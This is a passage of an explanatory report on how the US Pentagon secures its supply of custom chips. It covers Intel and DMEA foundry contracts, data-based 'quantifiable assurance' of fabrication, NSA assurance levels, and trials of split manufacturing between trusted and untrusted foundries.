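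The customers used the Intel 18A process (for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres). It has a new type of transistor and delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel said that early access had helped defence customers keep their designs within limits on size, weight and power, and that the prototypes showed it was ready to manufacture at scale. The prototypes are good evidence that defence companies can design for the process, but weaker evidence that Intel can produce the chips in volume, which also depends on how many working chips it gets from each wafer and at what price.

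Secure Enclave is intended for volume production, and Intel presents it as the next step for RAMP-C customers. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, describes it as an attempt to create production capacity specifically for the military's advanced chips. The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the US, funds the programme. The award is nearly as large as the ceiling of the ten-year GlobalFoundries contract.

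Secure Enclave could close most of the technology gap, but it might also recreate the dependence on one company. Blessing warned in November 2025 that the Pentagon was unprepared for the decisions Intel might make for commercial reasons. Intel's long-term commitment to 18A and the survival of its foundry business were then in doubt. Blessing recommended that the users of 18A form a coalition and prepare for a move to another process, and that Intel give them regular updates on its plans.

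Now that RAMP-C is complete, an early withdrawal by Intel looks somewhat less likely. Still, Intel needs large commercial customers to pay for its factories, and military orders will not replace them. IBM was also a large US company with a long government relationship, and it left when its losses became too great.

### Rapid Assured Access

In the summer of 2026 DMEA began looking for more foundries. Jamison (2026), in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*, reported that DMEA wanted long-term contracts with several companies, which would share up to $500 million. DMEA would agree the terms in advance so that a military programme could place an order without negotiating from scratch. It could also add companies as technology changed.

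Bidders need a foundry in the continental US that is already qualified for production, and they must offer several generations of technology. They must also supply process design kits and basic design blocks, and provide services such as testing, packaging and shared wafer runs. DMEA wants to buy from several companies roughly what it has bought since 2004 from IBM and then GlobalFoundries. This addresses GAO's 2015 criticism more directly than Secure Enclave does, but $500 million divided among several foundries over a number of years is a small sum in this industry, and it may do little to attract companies that ignored the Pentagon before.

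The Defense Microelectronics Activity amended the request five times and extended the deadline from 27 July to 6 August, according to its official notice, *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026). No award appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is too early to say which companies will take part or how advanced their processes will be.

### Which routes require accreditation

The GlobalFoundries contract relies on plants that, according to Defense and Munitions, have Category 1A accreditation. It is less clear whether the newer routes also rely on accredited plants. Smith calls the chips from RAMP-C and Secure Enclave "trusted" but does not mention DMEA accreditation, and the word could refer to other kinds of protection. Jamison does not list accreditation among the conditions for Rapid Assured Access either. However, the official notice promises access "regardless of project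 size and classification", so at least some of the chosen foundries will need cleared staff and premises.

Users of a contract that does not require accreditation would still be bound by Instruction 5200.44. An engineer who wants to use Intel 18A for a custom chip in a system the instruction covers would need a waiver, unless DMEA accredits Intel for that process. To justify the waiver, the engineer could argue that no accredited supplier offers anything comparable.

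Waivers seem to have been fairly easy to get. Blessing writes that the Pentagon has often exempted contractors from using trusted suppliers because of cost or schedule, and that many companies have got around the rules. If that continues, the newer routes could give the military much better chips but steadily reduce the share that comes from factories DMEA has examined.

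## Judging chips by production data instead of cleared staff

Since 2020 the Pentagon has been developing another way to gain confidence in a chip, which it calls quantifiable assurance. It relies on records of the particular chip's design and manufacture, rather than on the cleared people and premises that accreditation requires. In principle this lets the military use ordinary commercial factories, including the advanced ones that the accreditation programme never covered. So far it has led to a few pilot projects and a growing set of guidance documents.

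### What the reviewers look for

Chipmakers measure their own production closely, since a small drift in one machine can ruin many wafers. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) describes quantifiable assurance as an extra, independent set of checks on data the factory already has. Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led a panel of 27 experts who reviewed the method for Congress.

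The checks begin with the design. The designers hand over the chip's code, their test results, the outputs of their design software and a list of the blocks they bought from other companies. Reviewers look for functions nobody asked for and records that don't match. They can, for instance, compare the list of purchased blocks with the chip's floorplan, which maps where each block sits, and ask about any block that appears in only one of them. Some placement and routing techniques also make a trojan harder to add later or easier to find.

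Wafers travel through the factory in batches called lots, and software logs each lot's progress from machine to machine. Coleman lists several anomalies that this data could reveal. An unexplained delay might have given someone a chance to tamper with the lot. If the factory treated a military customer's lot differently from others, reviewers would want to know why. Production records can also show whether the factory made more chips than the customer ordered, so the method gives some protection against theft as well as sabotage.

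Suppose lots normally wait an hour between two machines, and one military lot waited nine hours. The most likely explanation is a breakdown, which should have delayed other lots too. If only the military lot was late, the reviewers could compare its measurements from before and after the gap, or hold it for inspection. Most anomalies will probably be innocent, and every investigation takes time. Coleman warns that a concern raised only after the work has moved on could seriously affect a project's cost and schedule.

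The reviewers would mostly come from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of government laboratories that look for weaknesses in hardware and software. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to programmable chips, lists four member laboratories, belonging to the NSA, the Air Force, the Navy and the Army. Coleman's panel wanted the programme office that ordered the chip to estimate the remaining risk from the data, rather than have the reviewers pass or fail the chip. As with waivers, this leaves much of the judgement to the people who need the chip.

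### What a forged record would do

According to Coleman, quantifiable assurance replaces accreditation's trust in people with trust in data. But the factory supplies the data, so someone who controlled its record system could delete the nine-hour wait, replace a sabotaged lot's measurements with a normal lot's, or leave surplus wafers out of the count. The reviewers would then see a clean record and trust the chip more than if they had no data.

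One employee may struggle to forge the records convincingly, because they overlap. To hide a lot's unauthorised visit to a machine, the forger would have to change that machine's log as well as the lot's, and perhaps the times of the lots queueing behind it. Coleman expects comparing different kinds of data to be very informative. In the pilot projects, however, reviewers mostly assessed each item separately because they lacked the software for such comparisons, so they could easily have missed an inconsistent forgery. Comparison also helps much less if the company itself is dishonest, since it could produce a complete and consistent set of false records.

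Some evidence does not depend on the factory's honesty. The panel recommended "canary" structures, which a designer builds into a chip so that later measurements can confirm some of the critical manufacturing steps. It also suggested built-in sensors and, for chips that need the highest integrity, having JFAC physically examine the finished device. Dorschel and colleagues showed that physical examination also has limits by building a backdoor from lookalike cells.

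The method also needs a modern factory. The panel thought the data would add little in old plants without automation, where people already control the process. In the newest plants, it thought cleared staff would be expensive and add little. Quantifiable assurance is therefore most useful in the newest plants, where accredited suppliers are hardest to find.

### The GPS receiver

The idea arose when the Pentagon wanted a small, low-power receiver card for M-Code, an encrypted military GPS signal that helps receivers withstand jamming and reject false signals. The card required a new custom chip, but according to Coleman, no accredited supplier had the technology to make it. The programme and its contractors looked for a different design, a different technology or a requirement they could relax, and found nothing workable.

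Instruction 5200.44 required an accredited supplier, and the Pentagon's acquisition office refused the programme's requests for relief from that requirement. The programme then wrote an analysis of how it could use a commercial factory and still meet its security requirements, consulting JFAC, Sandia and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, among others. The acquisition office approved this plan and cited it as a pilot for getting chips this way. More than 80 percent of the plan's measures later overlapped with the draft guidance for the lowest level of quantifiable assurance.

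US arms export rules were another obstacle. They restrict foreigners' access to the designs of military items, but they did not clearly cover modern chips that combine many functions. The programme argued that a design should be exempt if its specifically military features were loaded only after manufacture and nobody could discover them before then. The Pentagon helped draft a clarification of the rules, published in 2019, and the State Department ruled that the contractors' chips were not arms when they left the factory. Loading the military features later also left less for a dishonest factory to steal.

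Getting access to the technology took more than two years, so the Pentagon could not ask companies for proposals until December 2019. This appears to be the billion-dollar navigation project that the National Academies used as an example of delay. Blessing's account of frequent exemptions suggests that other programmes had an easier time, so the GPS case may not be typical. Still, it suggests that getting an exception can be slow when a programme has to justify it with a detailed security analysis.

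The exception did not give reviewers the complete design. The programme required its contractors to provide all design information and share it with JFAC, but confidentiality agreements and licences stopped them from including some critical purchased blocks. The government's experts therefore could not fully rebuild the design and verify it independently. They could not have checked the missing blocks for a trojan, whatever the factory's records showed. In August 2023 the receiver chip was still in design and verification.

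### The RAMP pilots

The Pentagon's main trial of quantifiable assurance was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), which is separate from the RAMP-C agreement with Intel. Microsoft led it and provided a cloud system in which defence companies could design chips and deliver the data. Coleman describes three pilot designs. BAE Systems contributed a microprocessor for spacecraft and a chip that mixes digital and analogue circuits, and Raytheon contributed a digital transceiver made as a chiplet, a small chip meant to share a package with others. Intel made two of the designs with its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third with its 12-nanometre process.

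Design work began in November 2021, the designs went to the foundries in December 2022, and the wafers were finished in May 2023. Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the government requested. They already collected all of it except the chips' country of origin. This matters because a commercial foundry is unlikely to reorganise its production for a customer as small as the Pentagon.

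Sharing the data was harder than collecting it. Each company used its own format and compiled the reports by hand. Licences for purchased blocks allowed only named individuals to see some of the material. Some design software companies also required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could look at their tools' outputs, which reviewers need to verify a design. Missing blocks affected RAMP less than the GPS programme, but the panel still called sharing proprietary data a major barrier. It doubted that the pilots' approach would work for many more chips.

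Coleman reports, without giving details, that reviewers in the pilots found inconsistencies, previously undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data. There is less evidence about factories. When the panel reported in August 2023, a preliminary assessment of the design data was complete, but the assessment of the manufacturing data was still under way. The pilots did not cover packaging, and they treated all threats as equally serious. Coleman does not mention any trial in which someone secretly altered a production lot to see whether the reviewers would notice. Without one, it is hard to estimate how much factory sabotage the method would catch.

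Pilot programmes, including RAMP, had the equivalent of fewer than four full-time government and contract staff working on quantifiable assurance. The panel called the work under-resourced and complained that the Pentagon had not defined success.

### What the 27 experts concluded

Congress ordered the review because it thought the Pentagon had set an impossible condition. The Pentagon had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until it had proved that quantifiable assurance protected chips at least as well as accreditation did. The National Defense Industrial Association (2021) also saw a need to prove new techniques before putting them into acquisition policy. But nobody had applied the same test to accreditation. As Coleman points out, the assumption that cleared staff have not subverted a chip is reasonable but impossible to prove.

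The panel included officials, academics and employees of defence contractors and chip companies. It concluded that accreditation mainly protects confidentiality and "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice protects a chip's integrity. If this is right, the programme falls short of DMEA's own definition of a trusted source. The judgement seems slightly harsh, since a chain of custody does hinder tampering, but it fits the fact that nobody is required to compare finished chips with their designs.

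The panel also rejected the name of the new method. It found that assurance can be evaluated with evidence and analysis but "cannot be measured or quantified". No formula converts clean factory logs into a probability that a chip contains no trojan. The Pentagon may have agreed, since Department of Defense Instruction 5200.50 refers to "evidence-based assurance", which it defines as justified confidence reached by evaluating evidence. The instruction lists the use of an accredited supplier as one piece of evidence, along with test results and a chip's security features. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention the factory process data that were central to the original idea.

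Accreditation and quantifiable assurance were both too narrow for the Pentagon's needs. The panel found that the vast majority of the chips the Pentagon buys bypass the trusted supply chain, mostly because they are off-the-shelf parts. Quantifiable assurance did not cover these parts either, because the Pentagon was developing it for custom chips and FPGAs.

The experts saw no need to choose between the two methods. They proposed treating each as an "overlay", a set of extra steps that a commercial factory could offer to customers who wanted it. Data checks would protect integrity, and classified designs would also go through an accredited flow. Estimates for adding a classified overlay ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel did not consider any of them credible without further analysis.

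### Whether the factory is the safest stage

The panel's most surprising finding was that mask and wafer fabrication are the least risky stages of a modern chip's production. It rated each stage by how likely an attack was to succeed and how much damage would follow, given the protections available at the time:

| Stage | Risk to integrity | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the programme |
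| Verification of the design | Medium-high | Depends on the programme |
| Mask fabrication | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium-high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the programme |

The panel concluded that the Pentagon should spend less on securing fabrication and more on design, packaging, testing and configuration. If the panel is right, much of the work on untrusted foundries has focused on the wrong stage.

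Coleman supports the ranking mainly by arguing that modern factories are highly automated and guard their customers' designs carefully, so changing a chip or the process without detection would be "extremely difficult". Coleman concludes that an attacker would find almost any other stage easier. This is plausible for an outsider or a lone employee, since a design team relies on software and circuit blocks from many companies, any of which could introduce a flaw.

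The public evidence is mostly expert judgement, though. Coleman gives no detection rate and does not describe any attempt to attack a fabrication line. The panel received classified briefings on threats, which may have contained better evidence. It also received briefings from Intel and GlobalFoundries, and one on how TSMC manages assurance. The companies know their factories best, but they benefit if customers believe the factories are safe.

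Those who fear factory sabotage can reply that the ranking depends on the factory wanting to catch the attacker. A dishonest foundry, or one under orders from its government, would control the checks meant to expose the change. The panel rated the consequences of altering a chip as high at every stage, so fabrication's low rating comes entirely from the likelihood of an attack. A buyer who considers the foundry's owner an adversary should therefore rate that likelihood higher, and fabrication could then rank as no safer than the other stages.

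Production data may also miss the attack by Dorschel and colleagues, which requires only an edited layout. If someone swaps cells in the file before the foundry makes the masks, the line can run normally, and its timing and process measurements may contain no anomaly. Comparing the masks with the designer's original file could reveal the swap, but only if the people making the comparison are honest and have the right file.

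The panel limited its review to recent digital chips, roughly 12 nanometres and smaller, and recommended extending the analysis to other kinds. Dorschel and colleagues studied older processes, so their results do not directly contradict the ranking. But the smallest process they studied had the most lookalike cells, which gives little reason to expect the problem to vanish in newer ones. The ranking is probably sound for the Pentagon's dealings with a well-run foundry that it regards as honest, but it is a poor guide for a customer who cannot assume the foundry is honest.

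### Late standards

Reviewers with good production data still need a standard to judge it against, and the Pentagon was slow to write one. A 2019 law gave it until 1 January 2021 to establish security standards for its chip supply. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (May 2022) found that the Pentagon had missed the deadline. Officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and the difficulty of creating new procedures. They had also begun the transition only in July 2020, less than six months before the deadline.

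By then the Pentagon had designated JFAC laboratories, funded their work and created a system for routing requests to them. The laboratories could not help every programme, but the official in charge of microelectronics had no authority to decide which ones they should help first. The NSA was supposed to co-lead the effort and analyse the threats, but it declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capabilities quickly enough. The DoD Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon set priorities for the laboratories and either find resources for the NSA's role or give the role to another organisation.

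### Levels of assurance

The NSA did end up writing much of the guidance. In July 2022, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defined three levels of assurance (LoA), according to how much harm would follow if a system failed or an adversary subverted it:

| Level | Harm from failure or subversion | Effect on essential military capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | A meaningful loss of government capability; harm to US personnel, property or interests | They remain available |
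| LoA2 | Grave consequences; serious harm | They may be degraded, but backups exist and the failure does not spread widely |
| LoA3 | Extremely grave consequences, possibly a threat to the government's existence | They are interrupted, and the failure may spread across many systems |

A senior acquisition official sets the level for the whole system, and the programme then assigns a level to each component. In the NSA's example, if an aeroplane is LoA3, all its critical components start at LoA3. A component can drop to LoA2 if its failure would cause only partial, acceptable degradation, or to LoA1 if its failure would have a negligible effect.

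Connections between components can prevent such a reduction. A chip that manages power may be simple and handle nothing secret, yet someone who controlled it might disable the whole aeroplane. The NSA does not allow a networked component to have a lower level than another component that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it, because an attacker could then enter through the less protected chip.

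The level determines which attacks the programme must defend against. The NSA grades an attack's difficulty by the access, technology and investment it needs. The easiest attacks need one available point of access, public technology and minimal resources, while the hardest need several points of difficult access and the commitment of a whole nation. The NSA also considers an attack's usefulness, which depends on its effect and on how well the attacker can control it. At LoA3 a programme may have to consider even "blind" attacks, whose results the attacker cannot precisely direct. These seem to include a foundry weakening transistors without a specific target, which hiding the design does little to prevent.

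### The August 2026 reports on custom chips

The NSA had covered all three levels for FPGAs by June 2023. According to *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the agency's list of its reports, the NSA published its first two reports on custom chips on 25 August 2026, more than five years after the deadline that the Pentagon missed.

One of them is a catalogue of threats with 18 categories of compromise, including design requirements, computer systems, design software and purchased blocks, according to the NSA announcement reproduced in IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus adds that the threats continue through wafer manufacturing, testing, packaging and delivery. The NSA therefore still expects programmes to consider attacks on fabrication, even though the 2023 panel gave them low priority.

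The other report is a guide to LoA1, the first of three planned levels. A programme starts with the catalogue, works out which threats apply to its chip, and chooses among several protections for each. One factor is how reliably an adversary could direct an attack at a particular target and time (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). The guide leaves the choice of protections to the programme and its contractors, so they can adapt it to very different chips, but two LoA1 chips may therefore have quite different protection.

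The guide's scope is fairly narrow. Rambus notes that it primarily covers packages with a single piece of silicon and leaves out the software that runs on the chip. The guide would only partly cover Raytheon's chiplet from the RAMP pilots once it shared a package with other chiplets. The guide also treats confidentiality as mostly separate, except where it affects assurance. That exception could matter for split manufacturing and logic locking, which are partly meant to hinder sabotage. Neither Rambus nor the NSA's announcement mentions either technique among the recommended protections.

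By early December 2026, the NSA did not appear to have published its guides for custom chips at LoA2 and LoA3, the levels for chips whose subversion would do the most harm. The RAMP pilots had tested only LoA1, so the Pentagon has no reported trial of judging these higher-risk chips by their production data.

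## How split manufacturing works and what trial chips showed

Whether a chip's buyer relies on accreditation or on production data, the foundry still has the complete layout. Split manufacturing withholds the upper wiring from the untrusted foundry, and a trusted, usually less advanced foundry adds it. Researchers have reported working chips made this way since 2013, mostly with old processes, but nobody appears to have announced a production chip that combines an untrusted foundry's transistors with a trusted foundry's wiring.

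The idea of split manufacturing predates the trials. Perez and Pagliarini trace it to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford wrote for DARPA around 2006. It may be older, since *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) cites a May 2004 patent application on the subject.

### From one layout to two foundries

The designer first chooses the split layer, the highest metal layer that the untrusted foundry will make. If the chip is "split after M3", the untrusted foundry makes M1 to M3 and the trusted one makes everything from M4 up. The trusted foundry also has to make the vias between M3 and M4, because modern factories fill the via holes and the trenches for the wires above them with copper in one step.

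The two processes also have to fit together. Each of the trusted foundry's vias must land on one of the untrusted foundry's wires, with some margin for error. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic rule:

$$W_{\text{wire}} \ge W_{\text{via}} + 2E$$

Here $W_{\text{wire}}$ is the minimum width of a wire on the split layer, $W_{\text{via}}$ is the width of the trusted foundry's via, and $E$ is the margin that foundry's rules require on each side. If the via is 100 nanometres wide and the margin is 10, the wire below must be at least 120 nanometres wide. If the untrusted foundry normally draws 70-nanometre wires on that layer, the designer has to widen them wherever a via lands, which takes up space and forces other wires to detour. Modern processes also have rules about the shapes of vias and the ends of wires, so satisfying the inequality is not enough.

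Engineers then design the whole chip with a hybrid process design kit, which combines the rules of both foundries. Among ready-made blocks, standard cells typically use two metal layers and memories use four or five, so a split after M3 cuts through the memories, and engineers have to redesign them. Perez and Pagliarini call this "a grave challenge".

Once the layout is complete, the designer divides it into two parts and sends the lower one to the untrusted foundry. That foundry builds the wafers up to the split layer, covers them with a protective film and ships them. The trusted foundry inspects them, aligns its own masks with the existing pattern, and adds the remaining vias, wires and outside contacts. The wafer surface has to suit both foundries' equipment. Nenni (2019), in *Physical Design for Secure Split Manufacturing of ICs*, lists focus as one problem, since a projected pattern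 is sharp only within a small range of heights.

The untrusted foundry can still run extra wafers, but it can't turn them into working chips without the upper wiring, so splitting hinders overproduction as well as theft.

Split manufacturing also delays testing. Until the second foundry has finished, many gates are not connected to each other, so nobody can test the whole circuit. This could help a foundry that weakens transistors across the chip. *Detecting reliability attacks during split fabrication using test-only BEOL stack* (Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi, 2014) proposes a separate set of upper wiring used only to test the untrusted foundry's work for such damage.

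### Where to cut

The lowest metal layers have the finest wires. Engineers measure fineness by pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires. In *Concerted Wire Lifting*, Patnaik, Knechtel and colleagues (2018) give the pitches for a 45-nanometre process with ten metal layers. They recommend splitting just below a layer where the pitch increases, so that the trusted foundry only has to make the coarser wires. The natural places to split are therefore M3, M6 and M8.

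| Split after | Finest pitch the trusted foundry must make | Oldest plant that might manage it |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 140 nm | 45 nm |
| M3 | 280 nm | 90 nm |
| M6 | 800 nm | 250 nm |
| M8 | 1,600 nm | 500 nm |

The last column is a rough estimate. The finest pitch in this process is 130 nanometres, about 2.9 times the number in the process's name, and the estimate assumes the same ratio for older plants. By this estimate, Sandia's accredited 350-nanometre process could finish the wafer only after M8. The estimate also leaves out the via rule and differences in materials, either of which could rule out a plant that can make wires at the required pitch.

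A high split is cheap but hides fewer connections, because the layout software completes most of them in the lower layers. Patnaik and colleagues tested this on four benchmark circuits, splitting each after every layer from M10 down to M1 and applying a known attack. The attack recovered much more of the netlist when the split was high. Designers can move extra wires above the split, but moving them at random made the chips considerably larger.

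A split after M1 hides almost every connection between gates, but the trusted foundry then needs equipment nearly as fine as the untrusted one's. In a later paper on stacked chips, *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) argue that splitting at a higher metal layer is more realistic, because there are few high-end factories and a customer is more likely to find a trustworthy one among those that make only coarse wires. This seems right, but a higher split also hides fewer connections and so protects the design less.

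### The IARPA programme

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its Trusted Integrated Chips programme in 2011. According to CIO's *US intelligence group wants to change the way chips are made* (2011), the agency wanted the US to obtain the fastest chips possible with "near 100% assurance" that they contained no malicious circuitry. The programme was to last five years and move from 130-nanometre to 22-nanometre chips. IARPA suggested having the untrusted foundry stop after the first metal layer, or making partial circuits on several chips and joining them in a US plant.

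IARPA lists seven prime contractors. The University of Southern California ran the shared wafers through its MOSIS service, and the other six designed chips. Sandia coordinated the work of the foundries. Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* summarises a talk by Dan Radack of the Institute for Defense Analyses that described their progress in October 2013. GlobalFoundries had made the transistors for all six designs, and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, had added the wiring.

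Each team then added something unusual on top. Raytheon added an array of light detectors, and Northrop Grumman added indium phosphide circuits for very high radio frequencies. Stanford added an experimental kind of memory, Bell Labs added optical components, Carnegie Mellon added tiny mechanical devices, and Cornell gave a programmable chip an ultrasonic communication layer. The programme was therefore partly about combining technologies that no single foundry offered, and a team could succeed at that without showing that splitting the manufacturing kept anything secret.

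The choice of foundries also made the trial fairly easy, because IBM was then the most advanced trusted foundry in the country and 130 nanometres was an old process for it. The trial did not show whether a much older plant could finish an advanced wafer. In 2015 GlobalFoundries took over IBM's factories, so one company then owned both the "untrusted" and the "trusted" side. A customer who relies on two companies not sharing what they know has to consider who might buy them.

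In October 2013 the programme was moving to 65 nanometres, with plans to reach 28 by June 2014. IARPA does not appear to have published overall figures for yield (the share of chips that work) or performance, or evidence that any team reached 22 nanometres.

### Chips that worked

The individual teams published more. *Building Trusted ICs Using Split Fabrication* (2014), by Vaidyanathan and other researchers, reports on 130-nanometre test chips split after M1. According to the abstract, which Nenni reprints, the loss of speed and the extra area were "negligible" compared with making the whole chip at the untrusted foundry.

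This is the strongest kind of split, so the result is encouraging. But the trusted foundry had to make every layer from M2 up, which is feasible at 130 nanometres and much harder in a modern process. A customer whose trusted foundry can make such fine wiring may be able to get the whole chip made there. Split manufacturing would still help if that foundry could make fine wires but not equally advanced transistors. This is conceivable, since Knechtel and colleagues describe the wiring as significantly less complex to make.

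The other well-known trial was an FPGA from Cornell. Hill, Karmazin and colleagues described it in a September 2013 paper, which is listed in Cornell University's *Asynchronous Field-Programmable Gate Arrays (AFPGAs)*. According to Patnaik and colleagues, the chip had 1.3 million transistors. It was asynchronous, so its parts passed data along when they were ready instead of waiting for a shared clock. This probably made the chip more tolerant of slow wires from the second foundry, which would delay a result but be less likely to corrupt it.

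The FPGA is good evidence that two foundries can produce a fairly large working circuit. It is a less suitable test of secrecy because an FPGA's function depends on the configuration the customer loads later. Even a foundry with the full layout would not learn what the chip was for.

Perez and Pagliarini summarise three successful demonstrations of split manufacturing as having close to zero faults and a performance loss of about 5 percent. For most military chips, that loss would be a small drawback, certainly compared with using a process several generations older.

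### A chip that failed

Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues describe a much worse result in *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs*, which Sandia released in 2017. The chip had eight metal layers. One foundry made the transistors and metal layers M1 to M4. A second foundry added M5 to M8, the test contacts, and vertical connectors for stacking the chip with others. Sandia tested the finished wafers, and every chip on every wafer failed.

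Chips near the centre of each wafer had broken connections (open circuits). The second foundry's etching had broken through a film of silicon nitride that protected the copper under each via. A hot cleaning step then oxidised the exposed copper, and the oxide blocked the contact. The problem was mostly in the second foundry's own process, since it affected the connections between M5, M6 and M7. A thicker film and a gentler etch solved it.

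Chips near the wafer's edge had short circuits caused by the handover. The first foundry had covered M4 with only 35 nanometres of silicon nitride before shipping. The second foundry put the wafers face down on a vacuum holder to roughen their backs, which damaged the film and scattered particles on the surface. Globules of copper, 10 to 20 micrometres across, then joined wires that should have been separate. Elsewhere, cleaning chemicals got through the damaged film and removed the copper from inside M4 wires. One of the hollow wires collapsed, and copper from the next layer pooled in the dip and caused another short.

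Both companies had to change their procedures. The first foundry replaced the thin film with three layers with a total thickness of 470 nanometres, and the second switched to a holder that touches only the wafer's edge. The engineers were still working on the short circuits when they wrote the paper.

Knechtel and colleagues call the preparation and shipping of wafers the "sole difference" that splitting makes to the supply chain. That may be true, but this step helped ruin a whole batch at Sandia. The engineers found the causes and most of the remedies were simple, so the failure does not rule out splitting. It does suggest that every new pair of foundries should expect to lose some early wafers while they learn to work together. The low fault rates in the survey may also understate how often faults occur, since researchers are more likely to publish a demonstration that succeeded.

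### Hiding the connections between separate chips

A designer can divide the circuit among separate dies (individual pieces of silicon) and hide how they connect, instead of having one foundry build wires on another's wafer.

| Variant | What the untrusted foundry makes | What the trusted plant makes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | Transistors and lower wires | Upper wires on the same wafer |
| Interposer | Complete dies | A carrier with the wires that join them |
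| Face-to-face stack | Both dies | The connecting layers between them |
| Split chip | An advanced die | An older die with the sensitive functions |

An interposer is a flat carrier, often of silicon, that holds dies side by side and contains the wiring between them. Its wires are coarser than those inside a die, so an old plant can make it. In a face-to-face stack, the dies are bonded at their metal surfaces, which allows many more connections. Patnaik and colleagues propose dividing the gates between two such dies and scrambling the connections in the layers that join them. A single untrusted foundry could then make both dies without learning how they fit together, so the scheme does not depend on two foundries keeping secrets from each other. The idea of splitting a stacked chip goes back to at least 2008, when the US company Tezzaron suggested it. Tezzaron was still promoting it in *Can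 you trust your chips?* (2015), on the grounds that a layer's function is not apparent until someone stacks it with the others.

The fourth variant keeps the sensitive part of the circuit away from the untrusted foundry. *Securing Digital Systems via Split-Chip Obfuscation* (2020) pairs a trusted die in an old process with an untrusted die in an advanced one, and treats the choice of what goes on each die as critical. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Tallinn University of Technology tried the approach on a satellite navigation chip. According to Research in Estonia's *innovative secure integrated circuit technology makes any sort of reverse engineering* (2021), they divided the design in two and had it made with a 16-nanometre process, which is much more advanced than the one used for the 130-nanometre chips. DARPA paid the chips' cost of about $400,000, and the project took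 almost four years. One trial is not enough to support the article's claim that this makes reverse engineering "virtually impossible".

Each connection between dies takes more space and power than a wire inside one, so a designer wants few of them, but secrecy requires many. *Revisiting Obfuscation Metrics for Trusted Fabrication of Designs* (Nigussie, 2023), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, found that cutting every connection would hide the design best but cost too much. It described a design that limits the length of hidden wires so that they do not slow the chip. The report still calls splitting the most promising way to disguise a circuit. It argues that the Pentagon needs such a method to use advanced foundries safely, because its trusted suppliers are at least two generations behind them.

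The growing use of chiplets should make these variants easier. Each foundry can follow its own rules and deliver a finished die, which can be tested before it is joined to others. Bonding also removes the need to land one foundry's vias on another's wires. But bonding makes assembly more sensitive, and Coleman's panel already considered packaging a high risk to a chip's integrity. Large foundries increasingly offer packaging, and if the untrusted foundry also joins the dies, it will see the connections the designer wanted to hide.

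An untrusted foundry can also put a trojan in a die without knowing what the other dies do. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a review by a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), lists this among the drawbacks of dividing a circuit into separate chips, along with the cost of designing several chips and the risk that someone will tap the connections between them. The group still expected the approach to suit many projects.

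### Why production has not followed

NDIA was much less hopeful about ordinary splitting. It saw "no visible near-term likelihood" of anyone combining an untrusted foundry's transistors with a trusted foundry's wiring. A Sandia engineer led the group's work on splitting, and another member came from Novati, whose staff processed wafers for the failed Sandia chip. Their agreement with this conclusion carries some weight because both organisations had put effort into the technique.

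The group mainly argued that every new pair of foundries amounts to a new manufacturing process. Hays (2017), in *New Methods to Instill Trust in Semiconductor Fabrication*, a set of slides from the same group, says that before customers will use a process, they expect design software, memories, cell libraries and other blocks proven in production, as well as data on how long the chips last. NDIA cites an industry executive's estimate that companies spend about $500 million a year developing blocks for TSMC's processes. A split process would start with almost no such blocks, and its few customers would have to share the cost of developing them.

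Foundries also have little reason to cooperate. To align masks and match materials, they have to exchange details of their processes, which are among their most valuable secrets. The untrusted foundry would be revealing these to help a customer that openly distrusts it. An advanced foundry also normally sells finished wafers, including the wiring, so a split order gives it less work and is more trouble to handle.

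Deciding who is responsible for defects is another likely obstacle. A foundry can usually test its own wafers and guarantee them. With a split chip, the first foundry ships wafers that nobody can fully test, and the second may damage them or find existing faults. At Sandia, a thin film from one company and a holder from the other together caused the short circuits. A research team can ask both companies to improve, but in production someone would have to pay for the scrapped wafers, and each company could plausibly blame the other.

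A trusted plant that makes only coarse upper wiring should be far cheaper than a complete factory, which is why the Potomac Institute wanted the government to own one. But Hays lists it as an open question whether an old plant can build its wiring on advanced transistors at all. The trusted plant could copy the advanced foundry's wiring process, which would avoid many mismatches. But this would give up much of the saving and require the foundry to license the process.

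Later accounts do not suggest that any of this has been resolved. In 2018 Patnaik and colleagues wrote that acceptance of split manufacturing was "behind expectations", mainly because of cost. Two years later Perez and Pagliarini found that splitting was not part of the chip supply chain and that willing, compatible foundries were hard to find. *TetrisLock* (2025), which borrows the idea to protect programs for quantum computers, still cites research papers, not products, as evidence that split chips are feasible. A classified programme could be using the technique. A customer can also split production between two accredited foundries, and Hays gives the example of joining one company's specialised transistors to another's copper wiring. This can produce chips that neither company could make alone, but it does not let the customer use a foundry it distrusts.

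## How the hidden wiring can be recovered, and the defences

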